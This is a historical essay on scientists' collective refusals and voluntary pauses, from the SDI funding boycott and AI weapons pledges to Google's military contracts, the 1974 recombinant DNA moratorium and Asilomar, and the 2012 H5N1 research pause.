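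Adenauer's concession to the physicists was smaller than it sounded. He had already renounced the production of nuclear weapons on West German soil in 1954, as part of the agreements that let the country join NATO. The weapons he wanted in 1957 were American, and the Americans would keep control of the warheads. Nobody was asking the physicists to build weapons, so he could accept their refusal without changing his plans.

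Voters did not force him to change them either. In September his Christian Democrats won 50.2 per cent of the vote and 270 of the 497 seats in parliament. In March 1958 parliament voted to give the army the most modern weapons, and over the next few years the army acquired aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads. The physicists had more effect on public debate. They gave the Social Democrats and the trade unions eminent allies in their 1958 campaign against nuclear armament, and several of them helped found the Federation of German Scientists in 1959. Lorenz, in a dissertation on the eighteen, finds that they had quite different motives for acting together, including public relations. Physicists who hoped to build reactors had good reason to distance themselves from the bomb.

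### The boycott of missile defence research

President Reagan reopened the argument about missile defence in 1983, when he proposed a system that would make nuclear missiles useless. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, began as a research programme, so in March 1985 its officials invited universities to apply for funding. James Ionson, who ran its academic funding office, reportedly told them that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and make Congress more generous. MIT's president, Paul Gray, answered that his university "will not be so used", according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*.

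In May 1985, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against accepting research money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). They soon merged their petition with a similar one from physicists at the University of Illinois. "We pledge neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", the signers wrote, in the version that the American Physical Society reproduces, and they encouraged others to refuse too. Vera Kistiakowsky of MIT explained in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986) that if many academics took grants, officials would present this to Congress as strong university support for SDI. By that logic, a refusal could do some good even if somebody else did the research.

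By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to refuse work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN* reprints a September 1986 report that the signers included 57 per cent of the professors in the top 20 US physics departments.

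Signing could put a scientist's research funding at risk. Support for other basic research was falling, by about 8 per cent in a year according to Kistiakowsky. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told the Senate that he wasn't interested in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research. But some signers gave up much more than others. Steven Weinberg, who worked on the theory of elementary particles, had little expertise to offer a missile defence programme. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts, as Physics Today reported in November 1985. Most of them worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, and had expertise that SDI could use.

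### Counting by department

The organisers released results for individual departments as well as a national total. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics professors had signed by the end of September 1985. In October, NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that 75 per cent of Princeton's physics faculty had signed.

These figures could persuade people with high thresholds, who sign only after many others have. A young physicist, for example, might sign once half of the colleagues who decide on her promotion have. She learns little from a list of six thousand names from all over the country, because she can't see how many people refused or what her own colleagues think. If she reads that 53 of 73 people in her department have signed, she knows that she would be joining the majority and that everyone else there also knows most have signed.

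Counting signers by department also divides one large crowd into many small ones. In Granovetter's riot example, replacing one person who had a low threshold kept almost everyone else from joining. If 60 departments each have their own count, a missing early signer holds back only her own department, and organisers can return to that department with good results from the others.

By May 1986 the organisers claimed majorities in 59 physics departments, though they themselves decided what counted as a "research department". It is hard to tell how many physicists signed because they had seen the published percentages, since the organisers were collecting signatures on many campuses at once. The campaign also seems to have been running out of new signers, because the total had grown only to nearly 7,000 by October, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against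 Reagan's 'star wars'*.

The percentages who signed could mislead people outside physics. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for telephone interviews with 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They thought SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 per cent. A physicist could consistently hold both views and still sign if she objected to the programme's scale or to how officials used her name. But a senator who heard that most leading physicists had refused the money might well have concluded that they wanted the research to stop.

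### Who took the money

Academics had submitted nearly 2,000 applications by August 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a fact sheet from Congress's auditors, records 94 research contracts from Ionson's office for the first year's funds, or about one for every 21 applications. If the boycott had persuaded nine out of ten applicants to withdraw, about two would still have remained for each contract, though perhaps not the strongest candidates.

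Universities were a small part of the programme. They received 1.9 per cent of the contract money that GAO could classify for fiscal year 1985, while large companies received 75 per cent. Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, pointed out that very little of its research was basic and that only a small proportion of engineers had signed anything. Scientists in industry and government laboratories could hardly have joined the boycott, because they seldom chose who funded their work, and for some a pledge would have meant promising to resign. More than 2,000 current and former staff signed a milder letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

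John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, hoped to slow the programme's growth to give Congress time to reconsider. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* shows what Congress did.

| Fiscal year | President's request ($bn) | Appropriation ($bn) | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
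| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |

Funding nearly tripled in five years, so the boycott did not stop the programme. Growth slowed sharply after 1986, as Kogut had hoped. But Congress had cut the 1985 request by 22 per cent before anyone signed the pledge, and it made deeper cuts for 1987 while it was trying to reduce the federal deficit. Some of SDI's supporters were also losing patience. Physics Today (1987) reported that conservatives in Congress had complained to Reagan that spending ten years on studies was "not politically sustainable". The boycott may have made it easier to vote for cuts, but the appropriations alone can't show how much.

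The budget of Ionson's office grew from $28 million to $111 million between 1985 and 1986, though part of the increase went to small businesses and medical lasers. The campaign had more success in changing how physicists argued about military funding. *Discursive Choices*, an academic study of the boycott, treats it as a social movement that challenged the usual relations between universities and the military.

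### The autonomous weapons letter and pledge

AI researchers began with an open letter, published in July 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. Governments had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but did not agree on a ban.

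Three years later the Future of Life Institute organised the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. Its signers observed that strong international rules were still missing, and promised neither to take part in nor to support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed when the institute launched the pledge in Stockholm (Future of Life Institute, 2018). They included Google DeepMind, its head Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk.

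Like the Göttingen physicists, most individual signers of the 2018 pledge had probably never been asked to build the weapons they renounced. DeepMind's signature mattered more because it had the skills to build them and belonged to a company that sold to the Pentagon. But the pledge did not make clear how much human involvement would keep a weapon from being autonomous, and nobody was responsible for checking on the signers. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model may not know what a military customer does with it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, but there was still no treaty.

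### Project Maven and Google's commitment

In April 2018, before the AI weapons pledge, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's contract with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They also asked him to adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 people eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

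On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Gizmodo reported from someone at the meeting that she had called the backlash terrible for the company. This is better evidence that the protest influenced the decision than the timing alone, because an executive involved in the decision gave the protest as a reason. The following week Pichai published AI principles listing applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would continue other work with the military.

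Google could drop its list of excluded uses whenever it chose, because nobody outside the company could enforce it. It deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge, wrote with another Google executive, James Manyika, that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In its revised principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer excluded weapons.

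In April 2026 Google announced a contract to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"), summarises a BBC report on employees who objected to Google's military work and gives the contract's main terms. The Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" (in translation). Hassabis could argue that this is compatible with the pledge he signed, but that depends on what counts as appropriate oversight and control. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts under its AI principles.

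Google employees protested again, but this time the company did not back down. Alex Turner, a researcher who tried to stop the deal, recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers told him Google would not give in. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's resignation in June. The engineer Sofia Liguori stopped work the day after the announcement and resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

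### How easily others could take over the work

Google's engineers had more influence in 2018, probably because the company needed them more than it needed the contract. Maven was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, while Google's annual revenue exceeded $100 billion. AI specialists were scarce and rivals were eager to hire them, so losing even a few dozen could have cost Google more than it earned from the Pentagon. But executives also hoped for much larger military contracts later, and by 2026 those were available and Google's competitors were accepting them. Protest had also become riskier. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its work for the Israeli government, and Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared for their careers. Google says it forbids retaliation.

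Even in 2018 the engineers could withhold only Google's help. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other companies, and Palantir became its main contractor. Franz Josef Strauss, Adenauer's defence minister, had similarly looked for a way around his own country's limits. In 1957 and 1958 he made secret agreements with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons together, which would have given him access to French physicists who had made no such pledge. Charles de Gaulle ended the cooperation after taking power in 1958.

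If several suppliers can each do a job, a boycott works only if all of them join. Suppose eight companies could each provide the AI a government wants, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all eight refuse is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. With a single supplier it would be 80 per cent. Each refusal also makes the contract more valuable to the companies still willing, which increases their incentive to accept.

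In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight other companies, including Google, that had agreed to provide AI for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Musk's SpaceX was also among the eight.

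## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the 1975 Asilomar conference

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of genetic experiment. They and their closest rivals badly wanted to do these experiments, whereas most of the physicists who boycotted missile defence research gave up money they could do without, and industry did that work anyway. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the biologists' request. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

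### How to put a foreign gene into a bacterium

Many bacteria carry small rings of DNA called plasmids, which they copy and pass on when they divide. To add a foreign gene to a plasmid, a researcher has to cut the plasmid and the foreign DNA so that their ends fit together. The enzyme EcoRI does this by cutting wherever the sequence GAATTC occurs and leaving a short single strand sticking out at each end. All these ends match, so if the researcher cuts a plasmid and some frog DNA with EcoRI and mixes them, pieces of the two stick together. A second enzyme seals the joins, and the result is called recombinant DNA.

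The researcher then puts the new rings into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. If the plasmid includes a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, a dose of that antibiotic kills the bacteria that did not take up the plasmid. Each surviving colony grows from a single cell and contains a vast number of copies of one piece of foreign DNA.

The first alarm came before this method existed. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*. When she mentioned this at a summer course in 1971, the teacher, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer gene (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg was annoyed, but he suspended the work after consulting colleagues. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald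 Davis discovered that EcoRI leaves matching ends, which made splicing easy. Mertz built the SV40 plasmids and then sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria.

Other biologists thought this caution was excessive. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, Berg compared carelessness to Russian roulette, while Francis Black of Yale suggested that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for progress against cancer. Blood tests later showed that everyone in Berg's laboratory had been exposed to SV40, though nobody fell ill.

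Berg lost scientific priority by holding back while others went ahead. Stanley Cohen, a geneticist down the hall, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) worked with antibiotic-resistance plasmids instead of tumour viruses. In March 1973 they were the first to grow spliced plasmids in bacteria. By October they had done the same with frog DNA, together with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Berg heard about this work only afterwards and was upset that he had not been first.

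### From the Gordon Conference to the Berg letter

Boyer announced the first result in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, although Cohen had wanted to keep it quiet until publication. In an account reproduced in *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), Maxine Singer, who co-chaired the meeting, says attendees discussed the hazards informally that evening. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study and, by a smaller but substantial majority, to publish the request in *Science*. Because of the second vote, every molecular biologist could assume that the others had read about the concerns raised at the meeting.

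The letter by Singer and her co-chair, Dieter Söll, appeared in September. It asked for an expert panel but not for a halt, and several groups were soon planning new experiments. The Academy turned to Berg, who met a small group at MIT in April 1974. Their answer appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

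1. making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have, and
2. joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

They also advised that experiments joining animal DNA to plasmids "should not be undertaken lightly", because animal DNA might contain hidden tumour viruses. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of this research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

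The signatures on what became known as the Berg letter were unusually credible. Berg had already given up an experiment of the second type. Cohen and Boyer, who themselves worked on antibiotic-resistance plasmids, also signed, as did James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The letter clearly had broader support than the proposal the Paris physicists dismissed in 1939, which seemed to have only two refugees behind it.

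The timing also gives some evidence of the letter's effect. Biologists had been able to read about the danger since September 1973 and the work had continued, but the listed experiments stopped after the letter appeared in July 1974. The comparison is imperfect because the frog experiment, published in May 1974, had made the danger look larger by showing that bacteria could copy DNA from almost any organism.

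### Three and a half days in February

About 150 scientists, more than 50 of them from outside the United States, met on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They had to decide whether the pause should end. Few of them knew much about infectious disease, and there was almost no data. Watson, who had changed his mind since signing the letter, heckled that they couldn't even measure the risks. Berg noticed that people readily saw dangers in everyone's experiments except their own. Pollack had likewise admitted that he was free to worry about SV40 because his own research didn't depend on splicing it.

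On the last evening, Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked to speak, explained what might happen to scientists and universities if recombinant DNA injured someone. Berg recalled that some of the audience "blanched". He thought the legal session changed the outcome because afterwards hardly anyone felt they could leave without recommending something.

The organisers drafted a statement but did not plan to put it to a vote, because they thought they would lose. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, asked for a show of hands. They had badly underestimated how many people agreed with them; according to an observer whom Grace quotes, no more than five or six hands ever went up in opposition.

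Cohen explained the result differently. He voted against, saw only two others do so, and later said that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak. If he was right, the vote overstated support, as public votes can when dissent is risky. (The Chicago scientists had voted in sealed envelopes in 1945.) But a few loud dissenters, including Watson, evidently weren't afraid, and the majority was so large that fear would have to explain a great many votes. A stronger objection is that the organisers revised the text after the vote. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, said that he had voted for a document whose contents "we don't precisely know yet".

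### Matching containment to risk

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead with safeguards, which should be strictest at the start and change as evidence came in. It described four levels of containment.

| Level | Typical experiment | Physical precautions | Bacteria and plasmids |
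|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | No eating or smoking, laboratory coats, prompt disinfection | Ordinary |
| Low | Combining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for anything that makes a spray | Ordinary until safer ones exist |
| Moderate | Cloning DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, filters, and air pressure that keeps air from flowing out | Weakened, so that they grow poorly outside the laboratory |
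| High | Work that could create a severe danger to people or the environment | Air locks, showers, treatment of all air and waste | Rigorously tested, and able to grow only in the laboratory |

Three kinds of experiment remained off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The last column of the table was the conference's main new idea. Suppose that one bacterium in a million escapes from a laboratory, and that a weakened strain has one chance in 100 million of surviving outside. If the two failures are independent, only one bacterium in 100 trillion both escapes and survives. Researchers could therefore do riskier experiments without building a highly secure laboratory for each. Biologists soon produced strains that needed a nutrient they were unlikely to find in a sewer. Decades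 later, however, George Church of Harvard and his colleagues found that this second barrier was weaker than expected, because such strains could live on the contents of burst wild *E. coli*, which are also found in sewers.

The NIH's advisory committee held its first meeting on 28 February, just after the conference. In July it produced draft rules that 48 biologists attacked as substantially weaker than the profession thought necessary. The committee revised the draft, and the NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants.

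### Why the pause held

Biologists in 1974 had strong reasons to race because discoveries were within reach and whoever came second got much less credit. For many of them, the game therefore probably started as a prisoner's dilemma. The table starts with the two-lab version and adds three features of the biologists' situation one at a time. The changes go in realistic directions, but their sizes are invented.

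| Feature added | Change in payoffs | How likely the other lab's restraint must be |
|---|---|---|
| None | Racing alone pays 5 | No probability is high enough |
| A lab that breaks the pause loses reputation, and perhaps its grants | Racing alone pays 3 instead of 5 | Above 2/3 |
| The pause is short, so a lab that falls behind can catch up | Restraint while the other races pays 1 instead of 0 | Above 1/2 |
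| An open race would probably bring in legislation | Racing together pays 1.5 instead of 2 | Above 1/3 |

The first of these depended largely on having one dominant funder. The NIH's director promised prompt action on the letter's requests on 18 July, the day Berg presented it to the press. Grace points out that nobody enforced the pause, but a biologist who depended on NIH grants could guess that a violation would count against the next application. Journals also made cheating less attractive, even without a formal ban on papers, because an academic gains from an experiment mainly by publishing it. Anyone who broke the pause would have had to either hide the result and lose the credit, or publish it and reveal the violation to colleagues who had kept to the pause. In the repeated game, this works like certain detection within a few months.

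The pause was short because the Berg letter proposed a meeting to consider how to resume the research. The conference took place seven months after the letter appeared. A scientist could wait that long to stay on good terms with colleagues, but might not have observed an open-ended ban. Some had to wait longer than they expected because, after the conference, they still needed suitable laboratories, weakened bacteria and final rules. Watson later said that his own plans were delayed by about two years.

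Other features made each lab more confident that the rest would hold back. The field's small size was probably the most important. Suppose a lab benefits from restraint only if every other lab joins in, and will hold back only if it thinks the chance of that is at least 1/2. In a field of five labs, it must think each of the others is about 84 per cent likely to comply, and in a field of a hundred, about 99.3 per cent. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, also thinks the small field made consensus easier.

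It is less clear how much the labs' control of materials mattered. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and Cohen had isolated the plasmid that made the first experiments work. But Boyer shared the enzyme freely. He recalls in Gitschier's interview *Wonderful Life* that a colleague gave Berg's group "enough enzyme to last a lifetime". Berg told Grace that the ingredients were soon on sale and that a school class could have done the splicing. A shortage of materials may have limited how many researchers could do the work at first, but it can't explain why those who had everything they needed also stopped.

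The list of experiments made clear what labs expected of one another. Berg and his colleagues kept it short partly so that people would accept it. They left out most work with animal DNA, although that work worried them, and a lab could comply without abandoning its whole programme. A vaguer request for caution would have let scientists draw the line just beyond their own experiments, as Berg saw them try to do at Asilomar.

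The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* examined six episodes, including this one and Szilard's 1939 attempt, and found several common features. Self-restraint seems more likely when the risk is salient, the field is small, credentialed scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support it, and the government looks ready to step in. Six cases are too few to show which of these matters most.

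### Breaches and ways round the rules

The claim that everyone observed the pause comes mainly from Berg and Singer, who organised the conference and had reason to be proud of it. No inspectors checked, but their rivals were watching closely, and some resented the pause enough that they would gladly have exposed a supporter who broke it. Neither Grace nor Yi reports a violation of the 1974 letter.

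Compliance with the later NIH rules was worse. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. His group learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept using the clones for weeks before destroying them. The group then published the work using a certified plasmid, but so soon after its certification that some people doubted the experiment had happened as described. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin, "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

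By then the incentives had changed, because Stanford had applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method in November 1974, during the pause. This broke no promise, since the Berg letter didn't mention patents, but it showed that Stanford was preparing for a commercial race while its scientists were asking others to wait. Berg knew about the application before the conference, but most participants did not. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks that if the news had come out, the effort would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

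Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. The NIH rules didn't bind private companies, but they changed what Genentech did. Cloning natural human insulin DNA required a laboratory at the highest containment level. Boyer had seen breaches derail other projects and didn't want to work in such a laboratory, so he commissioned chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the rules did not cover in the same way. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, later confirmed that the controversy had influenced the decision. By September 1978 bacteria were producing human insulin from the artificial gene. This is some of the clearest evidence that the guidelines affected behaviour. It also shows how a specific rule can lead people to switch to something it doesn't cover, though here the substitute was arguably safer, because the chemists knew exactly what DNA they were adding.

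Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, say that industry followed the guidelines voluntarily. According to Berg, companies did so because they had plants in residential areas, could afford safe buildings, and had a great deal to lose if they angered their neighbours.

The Soviet Union was a more serious problem because it had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme. According to Cobb, members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme. Soviet scientists went on to use recombinant DNA to develop weapons. The pressures on American biologists, such as grant applications and the opinion of colleagues, did not apply to a secret military laboratory.

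### Who should have decided

The most common objection to Asilomar is that the people who wanted to do the experiments also wrote the rules. The participants included no environmental groups and few public health specialists. Several attendees said openly that they wanted to keep the government out. Boyer himself thought this self-serving. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whose history of the controversy Grace draws on, suggests that the organisers refused to publish one working group's dissent at length because signs of disagreement might have invited others to take over.

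Berg replied that scientists won the public's trust by drawing attention to dangers in their own work, and that inviting about 15 journalists kept the meeting from looking secretive. His reply has some merit, since the scientists had strong incentives to say nothing. But Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy only in the short run and eventually produced "reactive distrust".

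The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a partial test of what would have happened if laypeople had decided. In the summer of 1976, as the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council held hearings on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. Singer came to defend the guidelines, but the council halted the riskier experiments for three months, later extended the halt to six, and appointed a review board with a non-scientist majority. The board questioned experts from both sides for months. In early 1977 it recommended allowing the work under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

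The scientists' fear that outsiders would shut down their research therefore looks exaggerated, at least in a city whose economy depends on two universities. The result also weakens the claim that the NIH rules were a whitewash, because a sceptical lay board largely accepted them. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research and passed none. Berg thinks Congress lost interest once people saw the technology's commercial promise.

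Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, genetic engineering of human beings and biological weapons. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but did not. By May 1973 the medical press was already describing human genetic engineering as a widely discussed worry, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States. Robert Sinsheimer, who attended the conference, complained in 1975 that it gave "no explicit consideration" to the broader social and ethical implications, as Inf'OGM (2025) reports.

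Baltimore and Berg answer, probably correctly, that the meeting succeeded because it kept to questions scientists could settle. Participants who disagreed about eugenics could still agree on which experiments needed gloves and filters. But this also let people treat the narrow agreement as though it had dealt with the wider concerns. The working group on plasmids did call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons, and after the conference Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency to ask whether the existing biological weapons treaty covered them. The final statement includes neither the call for a treaty nor the question about the existing one.

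### Whether the danger justified the pause

Recombinant DNA turned out to be very safe. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978, partly because biologists had discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't process, so an animal gene was unlikely to work in a bacterium by accident. Over the following decades the NIH revised the guidelines nearly 30 times. Most of the experiments they covered now need no special approval, and pupils do some of them at school.

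Watson concluded that the exercise had been a mistake. Berg accepted that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but thought caution was sensible when they had no data. He told Grace that most members of his committee had expected little or no danger but couldn't call the chance zero. If they thought there was, say, one chance in a hundred of a serious hazard, they would expect a harmless outcome 99 times out of 100, so that outcome is little evidence of whether a seven-month delay was worthwhile. Watson has a stronger case about the years of strict rules that followed, which were a much greater burden.

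The safe outcome limits what the episode can teach about truly dangerous research. Grace asks what would have happened if the hazards had been real. Rules that cut the number of escapes in half would halve the harm from a germ that causes stomach aches. But if escapes happened once a month and a single one could start a global catastrophe, the same rules would delay the catastrophe by about a month. She is also unsure whether the participants would have agreed to abandon a large part of their field, since many wanted to get back to work and some thought science should never be restricted. The pause shows that biologists would give up certain experiments for a while, but nobody asked them to give up the technology.

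### The anniversary meeting of 2025

Later scientists have often invoked Asilomar, and in 2017 AI researchers chose the same site to draw up a set of principles. But Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, which defines the model as a moratorium pending a meeting to sort out the issues, finds very few real repetitions. One person Michigan Public (2025) interviewed for the fiftieth anniversary found it hard to imagine another Asilomar, because the tools are now cheap and almost anyone can get them.

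In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers tried to correct the faults of the 1975 meeting by inviting young researchers, social scientists, activists and members of indigenous groups. They also took up subjects the first meeting had avoided, including biological weapons. Containment, the main achievement of 1975, was no longer adequate for every problem. Marken points out in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that containment makes little sense for organisms that people intend to release, such as modified crops or bacteria that clean up pollution.

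The participants produced 27 documents, which they called "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that these were weaker than the 1975 statement. The scientists of 1975 promised to restrain themselves, and the NIH could turn that promise into a rule, whereas the entreaties only asked others to act, which left a regulator nothing to adopt. The entreaties did involve less commitment, but a regulator can also act on a request. The NIH set up the advisory committee that Berg and his colleagues asked for in 1974, though they had sent that request to one official with the power to grant it and had already stopped their own experiments.

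Cobb, who attended the meeting, defends the entreaties as a starting point for argument and notes that no single issue dominated as it had in 1975. Organisers published any entreaty that at least 10 per cent of participants (about 30 people) endorsed. When an entreaty barely qualified, readers can't tell whether the other 270 or so participants opposed it, had doubts about the wording or never read it.

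## Later calls for moratoria in biology: flu viruses, embryo editing and mirror life

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers promised to stop one kind of experiment for 60 days while others discussed whether it was safe. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, found only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s. The flu researchers partly modelled their pause on that moratorium, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Biologists have since tried to prevent the birth of children from genetically edited embryos and the creation of "mirror life", organisms made of mirror-image versions of the usual molecules.

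### The flu pause of 2012

By 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That year, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Both groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic. Critics worried that the altered viruses might escape or that somebody might misuse the published methods.

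*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the US government's advisory board on such research had no power to block the two papers. The board first recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out some details, but in March 2012 it supported full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

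The pause met several of the six conditions. The researchers announced it in both journals and specified that it covered experiments making H5N1 more transmissible among mammals. The signers included the people most likely to do such work. They eventually extended the pause to a year.

But Fouchier and Kawaoka gave up less than Berg had in the 1970s, because they had already finished their experiments and submitted the papers to journals. Their reason for stopping was also different. When they ended the pause in January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that they had wanted time to explain the benefits of the work, describe the safety measures and let governments review their policies. Biologists had learned from the Berg letter that leading colleagues were unsure whether certain experiments were safe, but they could learn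 from the flu letters only that leading virologists were confident and willing to wait.

Fouchier and colleagues ended the voluntary pause, declaring that researchers with official approval had "a public-health responsibility to resume this important work". However, they told scientists not to restart in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for the research. The United States, the largest funder, had not, so work there and in foreign laboratories using American money remained on hold.

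The US health department issued its seven conditions a month later. One was that the virus must be able to arise in nature. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important condition. A virus that would never evolve by itself could start an epidemic only by escaping from the laboratory that made it, so there is little point in preparing for it.

### Rival statements in 2014

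In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014), a group of scientists that included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, responded with a statement on "potential pandemic pathogens". The group pointed out that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. It wanted to curtail the creation of new pandemic pathogens until someone had made a quantitative and credible assessment of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. It suggested starting with a modern version of the Asilomar process.

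Two weeks later 36 scientists, among them Fouchier and Kawaoka, published an opposing statement under the name Scientists for Science. They were confident that such research "can be performed safely". They argued that the best protection was well-run laboratories, "as opposed to limiting the types of experiments", and that the field was already heavily regulated, unlike recombinant DNA research in 1975. Paul Duprex, one of the organisers, acknowledged that the Cambridge statement had helped prompt the group to act, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*.

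The two groups disagreed about the size of the risk and about whether experts could weigh it against the benefits in advance. The Cambridge group wanted a pause until experts had done so. Scientists for Science replied that research results are often unexpected and build up over years, so nobody can weigh them accurately beforehand. If Scientists for Science was right, the condition for ending the pause might never be met to everyone's satisfaction.

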